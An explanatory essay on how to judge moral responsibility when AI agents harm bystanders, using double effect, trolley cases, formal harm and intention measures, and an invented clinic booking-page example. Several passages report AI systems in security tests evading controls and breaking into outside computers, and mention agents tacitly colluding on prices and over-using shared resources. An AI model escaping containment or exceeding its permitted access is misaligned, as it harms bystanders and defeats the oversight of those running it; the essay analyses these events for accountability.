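# Judging moral responsibility when AI agents harm bystanders

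## The question, the terms and an example

An AI agent is a system, built on a trained model, that receives a goal and takes its own steps towards it, using tools such as a web browser, often alongside other agents. Agents work in places that people share, such as websites, company networks and markets. When an agent's work there harms a person who had nothing to do with it, several parties might be morally responsible, or nobody might deserve the blame. The possible parties include the operator, which is the person or organisation that set the agent running and gave it its goal, and the developer, which is the organisation that trained the model.

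Since long before anyone built an AI agent, philosophers have argued about cases in war, medicine and self-defence in which someone pursuing a good end harms a bystander. Most of the tools for judging what AI agents do come from those arguments.

The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI systems in its cybersecurity tests had evaded technical controls and broken into outside computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?*, the law can deal with many mistakes by agents, and the harder questions start where delegation becomes loss of control. The moral question arises before control is lost, because two agents that do exactly what their operators asked can still shut a stranger out of a service the stranger needs.

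### Permissibility, blame and repair

Calling someone responsible for a harm can mean that they should not have done what they did, that they deserve blame, or that they must make amends by paying, restoring what was lost or apologising. In arguments about AI agents, it is easy to move from one of these judgments to another, although each can be true without the others.

A person can act wrongly and yet deserve little blame. In *Self-Defense*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) distinguishes having permission to act from merely having an excuse. Someone with an excuse has still acted wrongly but is less at fault, or not at fault at all if the excuse is complete. Suppose that a villain sends a trolley towards you, and you can save yourself only by turning it onto a stranger who cannot get out of the way. Thomson holds that you may not turn it. But she grants that if you did so in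 a moment of terror, we might think the act wrongful and still more or less excusable.

Someone can owe repair for a harm even when the act that caused it was permissible. In *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985), a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks the passer-by may throw the switch but also, more tentatively, that doing so wrongs the one workman, who never offered his life for the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) classes this as a lesser-evil justification, which requires the good to be much larger than the harm. Under such a justification, the passer-by may infringe the victim's right not to be killed, but the victim still has that right, which explains the widespread intuition that he has a claim to compensation. The operator of an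 AI agent might therefore be correct that the agent's run was permissible and that nobody is to blame, and still owe the victim something.

Some philosophers also use "responsible" in a weaker sense than "blameworthy". The same encyclopedia entry quotes Michael Otsuka's account, on which a person is responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. In one example, a careful driver with a well-kept car loses control of it through no fault of her own and heads for a pedestrian. Jeff McMahan, who writes on the ethics of killing, considers her responsible but not culpable, because she knew that driving carries a risk and chose to drive. Critics object that taking an ordinary risk and having freakish bad luck are not enough to make her lose her right not to be killed in the pedestrian's defence. This objection is strong when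 the driver's life is at stake, but much weaker when the consequence is a repair bill, which is closer to what most harms by AI agents call for.

### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable harm

A person intends a harm when it is their goal or a means they have chosen to reach their goal. Foot (1967) uses the word in this strict sense in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, and it includes means that a person regrets. In her example, we may be sorry to lock up dangerous people, but we still intend to confine them for the sake of our safety. A result that is neither the goal nor a means to it is a side effect.

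Foreseen harm is harm that the one who acted expected with some probability. Foreseeable harm is harm that they ought to have expected, whether or not they did. An operator who never considered the load on somebody else's website did not foresee that it would fail, but the failure may still have been foreseeable. The encyclopedia's entry on self-defence gives an example of harm that is neither foreseen nor foreseeable: a terrorist has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb, and the man has no reason to suspect it.

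Whether a harm was intended depends on its role in a plan, while whether it was foreseen or foreseeable depends on what someone knew or should have known. A side effect can be fully foreseen without being intended, and many of the hard cases involve harms of this kind.

A bystander is a person who is harmed by an activity but takes no part in it, threatens nobody and has not agreed to its risks. In Thomson's 1985 paper the "bystander" is the passer-by who throws the switch, while in her 1991 paper the bystander is the person who gets hurt, which is the sense that matters for harm by AI agents. On the condition about agreement, Thomson says that nobody asks track workmen to accept being run down for the sake of five others, even if they accept the danger of trolleys when they take the job. She adds that the verdict on throwing the switch would be no different if the six people on the tracks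 were young children.

"Necessary" also has two meanings. A harm may be necessary as a means, so that the plan works only through that harm. In Thomson's example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy young man, against his will, for his organs. If the young man vanished just before the operation, the surgeon could save none of them. A harm may also be necessary in the sense that there was no less harmful way to achieve the same end without an unreasonable burden. In Thomson's paper on self-defence, a man is trying to run you down with a truck, and you are carrying an antitank gun. If a shouted threat would stop him, you may not fire, even though he is trying to kill you.

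A plan is generally harder to justify if the harm was necessary as a means, but easier to justify if the harm was necessary in the sense of being unavoidable. Harm can be unavoidable without being a means. With only one switch and one side track, the workman's death is unavoidable if the five are to live, but his death is not what saves them. Philosophers who speak of a necessity requirement mean that the harm must be unavoidable.

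### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say when a person may knowingly harm someone uninvolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

Accounts of the doctrine of double effect usually start with Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the thirteenth century. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Aquinas answered, in the passage CCEL publishes online as *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and kill the attacker. His act is lawful if he intends only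 to save his life and the act is proportionate to that end. It becomes unlawful if he uses "more than necessary violence". Aquinas added that a private person may not intend to kill; only someone with public authority may, such as a soldier acting for the common good.

Whether Aquinas meant by this what later writers took him to mean is uncertain. The dispute turns on the verb "intend". If it covers only a person's final aim, then Aquinas merely forbade killing for its own sake, and left the defender free to kill as a means of staying alive. Vicente Alonso defended that reading at length in 1937. The Jesuit theologian Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, replied in 1949 with an argument from the text itself. Aquinas lets public officers intend a death, but only when they refer it to the common good, which is to say as a means; so "intend" must cover means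 as well. The reply is a good one, though Mangan himself claimed only that his reading was the more reasonable. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, argues that the principle changed in character between Aquinas and the later textbooks of moral theology. For judging cases today the later form matters more, and Mangan set it out in four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

1. The action is in itself good, or at least morally neutral.
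2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough to be in proportion to it.

The list doesn't explicitly require the person to look for a less harmful way, although Aquinas's limit on violence suggests it. Other versions do. Under the New Catholic Encyclopedia's version, anyone who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer, writing on war, went further and argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small. Mangan warned against treating his conditions as a formula, noting that moralists who apply them to identical cases often reach opposite conclusions.

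The standard example compares two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill nearby civilians. Suppose the number of deaths is the same and equally certain in both cases. Most people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly. The doctrine offers a reason, which is that only the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths. Even if the tactical bomber acts permissibly, the civilians keep their claims. In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan describes the harm that morally justified tactical bombers threaten as one that would infringe their victims' rights.

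The trolley cases show the same contrast with fewer complications. Foot introduced the runaway tram in 1967, with a driver who can steer only towards five men or towards one, and Thomson later added the passer-by at the switch. Thomson then moved the scene to a footbridge, where a very heavy man is leaning over the railing. If you push him onto the track, his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. One person dies and five live, as at the switch, but everyone to whom Thomson put the footbridge case told her that pushing him would be wrong. Under the doctrine, the man on the footbridge is a means to the rescue, while the workman on the side track is not. Foot illustrated the difference by noting that if the one man managed to cling to the tunnel wall and survive, her driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar.

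Thomson explained the two trolley verdicts by the victims' rights rather than by the doctrine of double effect, and philosophers still dispute whether the doctrine is true. They also disagree about how closely a harm must be connected to the means someone chooses before the harm counts as intended too. This is called the problem of closeness.

Under the doctrine of double effect, people can be responsible for a harm that nobody intended, though anyone whose software has hurt somebody may be tempted to read the doctrine otherwise. Foot used a real case in which merchants sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous, and people died. She compared the merchants with imaginary gravediggers who are short of work and pass the same oil around to create a demand for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths, while the merchants could truthfully say that no death was part of their plan. Foot called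 both groups murderers, and added that a believer in double effect need not think the merchants any less wicked. Earning a living is too small an end to justify those deaths, intended or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar medical example, in which a doctor may not justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by calling the death a side effect.

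Aquinas had already addressed this point in his article on killing by chance, which follows the one on self-defence in CCEL's text. He quotes Augustine as saying that harm we cause unintentionally, while doing something good and lawful, should not count against us. Aquinas limits this to people who take due care. A man who causes a death through a lawful activity without taking due care is guilty, even if he never meant anyone to die. Saying "the agent was only trying to finish its task" is therefore at most a partial defence, because it doesn't establish whether anybody took care.

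### A clinic's booking page

Most harm by AI agents is more ordinary than the bombs and trolleys of the classic cases, and it usually involves uncertainty, which those cases leave out. An invented example has both features.

A clinic takes appointments through a page on its website. The page fails for patients whenever it receives more than 1,000 requests a minute. Two firms, A and B, each send an AI agent to copy the list of appointment times still open. An agent can run fast, at 600 requests a minute, and finish in 10 minutes, or run slow, at 300 a minute, and finish in 20. Patients make too few requests to affect the totals.

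| Firm A's agent | Firm B's agent | Requests a minute | Booking page |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 600 | works |
| fast | slow | 900 | works |
| slow | fast | 900 | works |
| fast | fast | 1,200 | fails for patients |

Both agents run fast, so the page is over its limit for ten minutes, and 40 patients who try to book cannot. Some of the agents' requests fail too, but the agents retry them and both still finish on time. Each operator knew the page's limit and had estimated a 20% chance that the other firm's agent would run fast. Neither operator told its agent to keep patients out, and neither firm gains from the patients' failure to book.

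Judging the case means taking its questions in order, because the answer to one often settles what the next is about. The first questions are whom the two runs harmed and who could have foreseen it. The next are whether the harm was a means or a side effect in each agent's plan, and how much that difference matters. Whether the runs were permissible also depends on whether a less harmful method was reasonably available and whether the good the firms sought justified the risk. These questions must be answered before there is a definite act to blame someone for and the search can turn to the people behind the agents. Because neither run would have brought the page down without the other, any responsibility has to be divided between the firms. Repair comes last, because the 40 patients may have a claim even if every earlier answer favours the operators.

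## Who was harmed, and who could have foreseen it

Whether the two runs harmed the 40 patients who could not book is less obvious than it looks. The answer depends on comparing what happened to them with what might have happened instead, and philosophers disagree about which alternative to use.

### What harm is measured against

On the most widely discussed account, an event harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. If firm A's agent had run slow, the booking page would have received 900 requests a minute instead of 1,200 and would have kept working, so A's fast run harmed the patients. B's fast run harmed them for the same reason.

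Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take up two problems with this account that the philosopher Ben Bradley considered very serious. Bradley illustrates the first with a case in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so on the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. The same problem can arise with software. Suppose the clinic's hosting company was about to take the booking page down for repairs during the same ten minutes, but postponed the repairs because the page was already failing. The agents kept the patients from booking, but on the simple comparison this did no harm, because the patients could not have booked either way.

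The second problem is that the simple comparison counts every failure to help as a harm. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him.

Beckers and his co-authors try to solve both problems with one definition. They give each possible outcome for a person a number from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), called its utility. They also set a default utility, which is the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms the person if two conditions hold:

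1. The person's actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses "cause" in a technical sense. To test whether an event caused an outcome, we imagine that the alternative happened instead, and we may hold other actual facts fixed. In the case of the postponed repairs, we hold fixed that the hosting company did not take the page down, and imagine that A's agent ran slow. The page then works, so the fast run caused the failure. Under the first condition, Batman did not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect any and so did not fall below his default. If Robin had been Batman's caddie for years and had received a new set at the start of every season, the default would plausibly include the clubs, and Batman would have harmed him.

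The paper's main example is a self-driving car on a highway. The car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. If the car had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. The paper sets Bob's utility at 1 if he escapes injury, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and it takes 1 as the default.

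Bob's actual outcome, 0.5, is below the default. To check the second condition, we imagine that the car doesn't steer into the fence, while holding fixed that it never hit the stationary car. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury, and the car harmed him.

That verdict seems hard on the manufacturer, since the car spared Bob something worse. The paper therefore also defines strict harm. An event strictly harms someone only if the alternative would not, in fact, have left that person worse off. Doing nothing would have left Bob at 0, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without injury. If he is right about his driving, alerting him would have left him at 1, and the car strictly harmed him.

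The definition does not settle this dispute and was not meant to, but it shows that the two sides disagree over which options belong on the list. The manufacturer's position looks weak to the extent that the manufacturer itself limited the car to two options. Operators of AI agents can argue the same way. Suppose A's agent had noticed that the clinic's page was about to crash for the whole day, and had closed it for ten minutes instead. The operator could say that patients would otherwise have lost access to the page for a day. The patients would answer that the agent could have stopped sending requests.

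### A default outcome or a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also measure harm against a default, but their default is an action. An action's harm is the utility it loses compared with the default action. Whoever uses the measure chooses the default, which need not be doing nothing. For a doctor, it might be whatever the clinical guidelines recommend. They point out that ordinary statements about harm often assume a default action without saying so.

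They use the measure to make decisions as well as to judge them. The best action has the highest value of *U* − *λh*, where *U* is the action's expected utility, *h* is its expected harm, and *λ* is the extra weight the decision-maker gives to avoiding harm.

Suppose finishing ten minutes sooner is worth as much to firm A as ten bookings are to the patients. A estimates a 20% chance that the other agent runs fast, so a fast run loses an expected 0.2 × 40 = 8 bookings. Counting a slow run as zero, the expected utility of a fast run is 10 − 8 = 2. If running slow is the default action, the expected harm of running fast is 8 and its score is 2 − 8*λ*, so the firm should run fast only if *λ* is below 0.25. But if running fast is the default action, a fast run does no harm by definition. Its score is then 2 for any *λ*, and a slow run cannot score higher.

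This is a serious weakness when the people at risk are bystanders. If every firm in a trade runs its agents fast, then running fast is the obvious candidate for the default, and the measure no longer counts the resulting harm. Beckers and colleagues raise the same objection with a medical case. A doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but Richens's measure counts no harm if following the guidelines was the default. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same critics add that one choice of default action would favour leaving a patient untreated over giving a treatment that established medical practice supports.

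A default outcome avoids this difficulty, because a patient's claim to a working booking page is no weaker when more firms run their agents fast. But somebody still has to choose the default, and that choice can determine whether an act counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. The customer plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where a waiter's income depends on tips, but merely fails to benefit him in a European country where nobody expects a tip. They consider this flexibility a strength of their definition, since people who disagree about harm often disagree about the default, but they offer no general method for choosing one.

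The best way to judge whether bystanders were harmed is to compare what happened to them with what they could reasonably have counted on without the agents. Patients could count on the clinic's page working, apart from ordinary faults, because it exists so that they can book. If the clinic had announced that the page would be closed that day, a patient who tried it anyway would have lost nothing.

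### Who counts as a bystander

The patients took no part in the copying, threatened nobody and had not agreed to its risks. Some other people whom agents can hurt are harder to classify, because a person may have accepted one risk of an activity but not another.

Suppose, for example, that firm A finishes its list early and wins customers from a third firm, its rival C. C is worse off, but it had no claim to keep those customers, so it has suffered no harm it can complain of. If A's agent had instead taken C's website offline, C would have as good a complaint as the clinic. Firms that compete for customers accept the risk of losing them, but not the risk that a competitor's software will break their systems. When firms send their agents into a marketplace with agreed rules, those rules are good evidence of which risks each firm accepted.

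People who share a server or a service with an agent are usually bystanders too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a team of agents that shares a fixed daily allowance of requests to an online service. Each agent gets more done by using the service freely, but together they exhaust the allowance early and every agent's task stalls, including the tasks of agents that used little. Someone who depends on one of these agents uses the service but has no part in exhausting it. They have accepted ordinary delays, but perhaps nothing worse. A pharmacy whose website shares a server with the clinic's, and goes down when the server does, is a clearer case because it has no dealings with either firm.

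The clinic owns the page that the agents visit. By putting the page online, it accepted that strangers would look at it, but it did not accept so many requests that patients could not use it. If the clinic had invited the two firms to test how much traffic the page could handle, it would have agreed to the risk of a failure and would not be a bystander. Its patients would still be bystanders, because the clinic cannot accept that risk for them.

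Consumers who pay higher prices are the hardest case. Sellers' pricing agents may each learn, by watching the others, that cutting prices is unprofitable. Prices then settle above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms did not use language models, but researchers have since shown language-model agents doing the same in simulations.

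A driver who buys petrol takes part in the market but not in how sellers set their prices. Whether a high price harms the driver depends on the default, which here is the price buyers are entitled to. A high price is a harm if buyers are entitled to a price that sellers reached by competing, but only a withheld benefit, like the golf clubs, if they are entitled to no more than whatever price sellers choose. The view that buyers are entitled to a competitive price fits better with the usual reason for having a market and with marketplace rules that forbid sellers to collude. On that view, the driver is a bystander to the collusion, but not to an ordinary price rise caused by more expensive crude oil.

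### Whose estimate counts

An operator can accept that its agent harmed bystanders but say that it did not expect the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, hold that we should not generally blame people for an outcome they did not think their action could affect, provided their beliefs were reasonable. Their measure of blame depends on how much more likely the action made the outcome, so it varies with whose estimate of that likelihood is used.

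Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples in which we should not judge a person by his own estimate of the probability of harm. In the first, a man drinks several bottles of beer, drives off and runs over a pedestrian. He may sincerely have thought an accident unlikely, but we don't judge him by that belief. In the second, a doctor honestly believes a drug has no harmful side effects. The literature sent to him warns specifically about patients with a certain heart condition, but he is too lazy to read it, and a patient with that condition takes the drug and dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say we should use the probability the doctor should have had, which is the one he would have reached by reading the literature.

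The driver knew he had been drinking but misjudged what that meant, while the doctor was missing a fact. An operator who knows that their agent will use more than half the capacity of someone else's page, and dismisses this as unimportant, resembles the driver. An operator who never looks for the page's rules resembles the doctor.

The probability someone should have assigned to a harm is also different from the one hindsight suggests. The clinic's page did fail, but this doesn't show that anyone should have been sure it would. The doctor who followed the guidelines harmed the patient who had the very rare allergic reaction, but wasn't careless.

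Ignorance is blameworthy, then, when the person had reason to look for the information, could have found it with modest effort, and would have acted on a different estimate after finding it. There is an objection to blaming people for ignorance at all. The doctor presumably did not think he was endangering anyone when he ignored the literature. If he is to blame for the death only because he is to blame for not reading it, and he did not realise that not reading it was dangerous, we have to look for an earlier failing, and may never find one he committed knowingly.

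The objection has some force when people are blamed for things that never crossed their minds. It is weaker in the doctor's case, because doctors know why drug companies send out warnings. It is weaker still for an organisation that runs AI agents, where somebody usually approves a run and knows at the time what nobody has checked. If a manager approves a run on a stranger's website, knowing that nobody has read the site's rules, there is no need to trace responsibility back to anything earlier.

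The clinic example can now be worked through with both estimates. Each operator thought there was a 20% chance that the other firm's agent would run fast, which gives an expected 8 patients locked out. No single run would lock out 8 patients, of course. The operators were accepting one chance in five of locking out 40. Now suppose that the clinic had published a traffic notice, which said that other firms' agents were often running fast at that time of day. An operator who read it would have put the chance at 60%:

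| Estimate | Chance that the other agent runs fast | Expected patients locked out |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator believed | 20% | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| What it would have believed after reading the notice | 60% | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |

If the notice was easy to find, we should hold the operator responsible for running the agent with an expected 24 patients harmed, even though it thought the risk was smaller. The operator can't deny that it foresaw the harm, because its own estimate of the risk was 20%. The unread notice affects only how large a risk it should have seen.

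What the notice said also matters. If it had said that other agents hardly ever ran fast, and a careful reader would have put the chance at 5%, the expected number would have been 2. The operator would still have been careless not to read it, but that would have made no difference, because the operator had already assumed something worse.

Harm that is unlikely on a single run can also become likely over repeated runs. If firm A runs its agent fast on five days, with an independent 20% chance of failure each day, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A firm that sets up a daily job should therefore expect patients to be locked out within the week.

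### The kind of harm or the route to it

Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described, since any accident is foreseeable as "something going wrong" and none is foreseeable down to the second at which the page failed. Operators often say after an accident that nobody could have predicted that exact chain of events. This is nearly always true, so accepting it as an excuse would clear almost every operator.

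On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach, the probability of an outcome covers every situation in which the action would lead to it, however the action does so. If the outcome is defined as patients being unable to book, its probability includes both the chance that the page fails under the load and the chance that the clinic's security software reacts to a fast run by blocking all visitors.

It is sensible to describe the harm at the level of detail at which a careful person would know what to do differently. Anyone who foresees that a fast run may somehow keep patients from booking has a reason to slow down, even without knowing the exact cause. But suppose the fast run had set off an unknown fault in the clinic's software that emailed medical records to strangers. Running slowly would have prevented that too, but only by luck. The operator could have foreseen the lockout but not the leak,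 because nothing about the traffic suggested that records might get out.

The distinction is especially useful for autonomous systems, because people give an agent a goal instead of a list of steps so that nobody has to work out the steps in advance. The operator knows that it cannot predict those steps and chooses to run the agent anyway, so giving the agent more freedom does not necessarily leave the operator with less to answer for. Some risk assessors treat this unpredictability as a known risk. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors refuse to approve behaviour that they cannot characterise.

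A vague awareness that any action might have unforeseen consequences is not enough for blame, but an operator can know much more than that. An agent's access limits the kinds of harm it can do. An agent that can only read public pages may overload them, while one with access to a company's email and bank account may send false messages or spend money. The operator can identify these kinds of harm without predicting the agent's individual steps, and should foresee them.

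### Foresight when agents interact

In the clinic example, neither firm would have discovered the problem by testing its own agent. One agent running fast sends 600 requests a minute and the page still works, so the test passes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Agents that adapt to one another can also create feedback loops, which make the group's behaviour hard to predict even for someone who understands each agent.

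Reid and colleagues add that when the agents belong to different organisations, no participant can see how the others have built or configured their agents, so none can test the whole system alone. This gives operators a real excuse for failing to foresee some things. For example, Firm A could not have known from its own records how fast B's agent would run.

The excuse covers less than it may seem to, because the same authors also write that the risks of multi-agent systems "rarely happen without warning". They say this about systems that a single organisation controls, and they give no count of failures to support it. They reason that such failures grow out of conditions an operator can identify beforehand. For systems that cross organisational boundaries, they again list conditions to look for, including many agents acting on the same signals at the same time and many agents drawing on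 the same resource.

An operator who sends an agent to a busy shared service may be unable to predict exactly how a failure will happen, but has had plenty of warning about the kind of failure to expect. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Reid and colleagues describe, language models shared a resource such as a fishery or a pasture, which would renew itself if they did not take too much. Although the models had neutral instructions and could have chosen a sustainable strategy, they quickly used the resource up in most rounds. Earlier, automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American shares.

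Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation without access to other firms' agents should also simulate plausible ones, for example by running more copies of its own. They caution that such a test is only as good as its assumptions about the other agents. If firm A had pointed two copies of its agent at a replica of the booking page, it would have seen the page receive 1,200 requests a minute and fail. Firm A would then have known what happens if B runs fast, but it needed the clinic's notice to judge how likely that was.

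### When other people's accidents count as warnings

Operators should be expected to foresee more harms as accidents become public. That expectation grows more slowly with AI agents than it could because, according to Reid and colleagues, data on real failures remains scarce. Public databases record a failure only once the harm is known, and companies worried about their reputations are reluctant to report the subtler failures they find internally. Operators cannot be blamed for being unaware of an accident that another company hid, and that company may bear some of the blame for what they fail to foresee.

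For this reason the disclosures of 2026 matter morally as well as technically. Whatever warning signs came earlier, once OpenAI had described the intrusion at Hugging Face, everyone else had reason to know that agents in a security test could get out and break into a stranger's computers. Anthropic, Meta and Google, which also develop AI models, disclosed breaches in tests of their own. Before these disclosures, an organisation running such a test might reasonably have thought an escape too unlikely to plan for. One that starts a test now should treat escape as a real possibility and check for itself that the barriers around the test work. If it hasn't followed the news, it is in the same position as the doctor who did not read the literature.

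A disclosure should change an operator's estimate more when the operator's activity more closely resembles what went wrong. The warning is strongest for the company that had the accident, which knows details it may not have published. It is nearly as strong for others that give agents hacking tasks on machines with some connection to the internet. It is much weaker for the two firms copying appointment times, whose agents had no reason to break into anything. The notice on the clinic's website warned those firms instead.

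## Was the harm a means or a side effect?

Both operators in the clinic example foresaw that patients might be unable to book, but that doesn't settle whether the patients' failure to book was part of the plan behind each run. This is harder to determine for an AI agent than for a bomber pilot, because the operator supplies only a goal and the agent works out most of the plan. Looking for chosen means in that plan makes sense only if an AI agent can intend something.

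### Can an AI agent intend anything?

Many researchers avoid saying that an AI system can have intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives examples. One group that studies manipulation writes only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. Another defines lying by language models without mentioning intent, because intent has no clear definition for such models. Murray Shanahan warns against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", because these words encourage us to treat the systems as people. A model trained on human writing will readily produce the sentence "I intend to finish today", so the sentence alone is poor evidence that the model intends anything.

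Ward and colleagues answer the worry with a definition of intention that an observer can test. It covers the intention *with which* someone acts, which depends on their reasons for choosing one action over another. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. An agent intends an outcome, in this functional sense, if the outcome explains its choice. An observer can apply the definition without settling whether the agent is conscious.

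The best argument for using the word this way is that it marks a real difference between agents. Suppose one agent brings the clinic's page down by accident, while another does so as a step towards its goal. If the clinic doubles the page's capacity, the first agent will carry on and do no harm. The second will send twice as many requests or look for another way to take the page down. Anyone who has to predict or prevent the next outage needs to know which kind of agent they are dealing with.

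One objection is that the functional sense is too easy to satisfy. A thermostat switches the heating off once the room is warm, so by this standard it intends the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they consider it more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, one that chooses whatever best serves its goals. An agent that can find three different routes to an outage fits that model much better than a thermostat, which responds to one reading in one way.

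A deeper objection is that a person who intends to hurt someone usually understands what the injury will mean to the victim, and we can demand that they justify it, while it is doubtful that either is true of current AI agents. This is a reason not to blame the agent, but we can say it intended the harm in the functional sense without blaming it. To apply the doctrine of double effect, we need to know whether the harm was an end or a means in the agent's plan, and a plan can have that structure even if the agent is not a fit target for blame.

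### A test based on fixing the outcome

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if we disapprove of it. Suppose one person turns a runaway trolley to save five people, another turns one to save a rare wildflower, and each trolley kills a workman. Neither plan needs the workman's death, but many of us would be tempted to say that only the second person intended it. To use intention to help decide whether an act was wrong, we need a way to identify it that doesn't depend on whether we already think the act was wrong.

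Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer one. To find out whether an agent intended an outcome, we imagine that the outcome was going to happen anyway and ask whether the agent would still have had reason to act as it did. More exactly, let *a* be the action that the agent took and *O* a set of outcomes. The agent intended to affect *O* if two conditions hold:

1. If every outcome in *O* were fixed as it would be under *a*, some alternative action would have at least as high an expected utility for the agent as *a* actually had.
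2. No smaller part of *O* would be enough to make the first condition true.

An agent also intended to affect everything in a set that meets both conditions. The test considers sets because people often act for several reasons at once. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. He wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Checking one death at a time would therefore give the absurd result that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both deaths.

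The second condition, minimality, keeps side effects from counting as intended. Suppose Louis wants only Rufus dead. Fixing both deaths would remove his reason for planting the bomb, but so would fixing Rufus's death alone. Fixing Sibella's death is unnecessary, so he did not intend her death.

The alternatives used in the test form the *reference set*, and the choice of this set can change the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Running any programme has an overhead of 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so its value after overhead is 8. Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, so its value is 6. Daniel chooses programme 1, and it seems clear that he intends to support both schools and clinics.

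If programme 2 is in the reference set, however, fixing the 5 schools is enough to make programme 2 better than programme 1, because it would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. By minimality, Daniel intended to support only schools. The problem disappears if the only alternative is to do nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 with only the schools fixed, 4 with only the clinics fixed, and 9 with both fixed, so he intended to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should often contain a default action, and sometimes the action that society regards as the moral one.

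### Three versions of the clinic example

The clinic example can be varied so that the same 40 patients are unable to book but the agent's aim is different.

- (a) **Speed.** As before, firm A's agent sends 600 requests a minute in order to finish sooner. Firm B's agent does the same, and the page fails.
- (b) **A rival.** The clinic has given a rival firm's agent a ten-minute slot in which to collect the list of appointments. Firm A's agent sends 1,200 requests a minute throughout the slot. The page fails, and the rival's agent misses its slot.
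- (c) **Customers.** Firm A runs a paid booking service. Its agent sends 1,200 requests a minute so that patients who can't use the clinic's page will pay to book through the firm instead.

Suppose that in each version success is worth 10 to the agent and the extra traffic subtracts 1, so the run is worth 9. The only alternative in the reference set is to run slow, which is worth 0. An outcome counts as intended if guaranteeing that outcome would make the slow run worth at least 9.

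| Version | Value of the actual run | Value of a slow run if the page failed for everyone anyway | Value of a slow run if only the patients were unable to book anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Speed | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) A rival | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| (c) Customers | 9 | 10 | 10 |

When the agent's only goal is speed, the patients' failure to book is a side effect, because it doesn't help the agent finish sooner. When the goal is to gain customers, their failure to book is a means, because it sends them to the paid service. The version with the rival is harder to classify, because the agent intended the page to fail for everyone, including the patients, but their failure to book didn't serve its goal.

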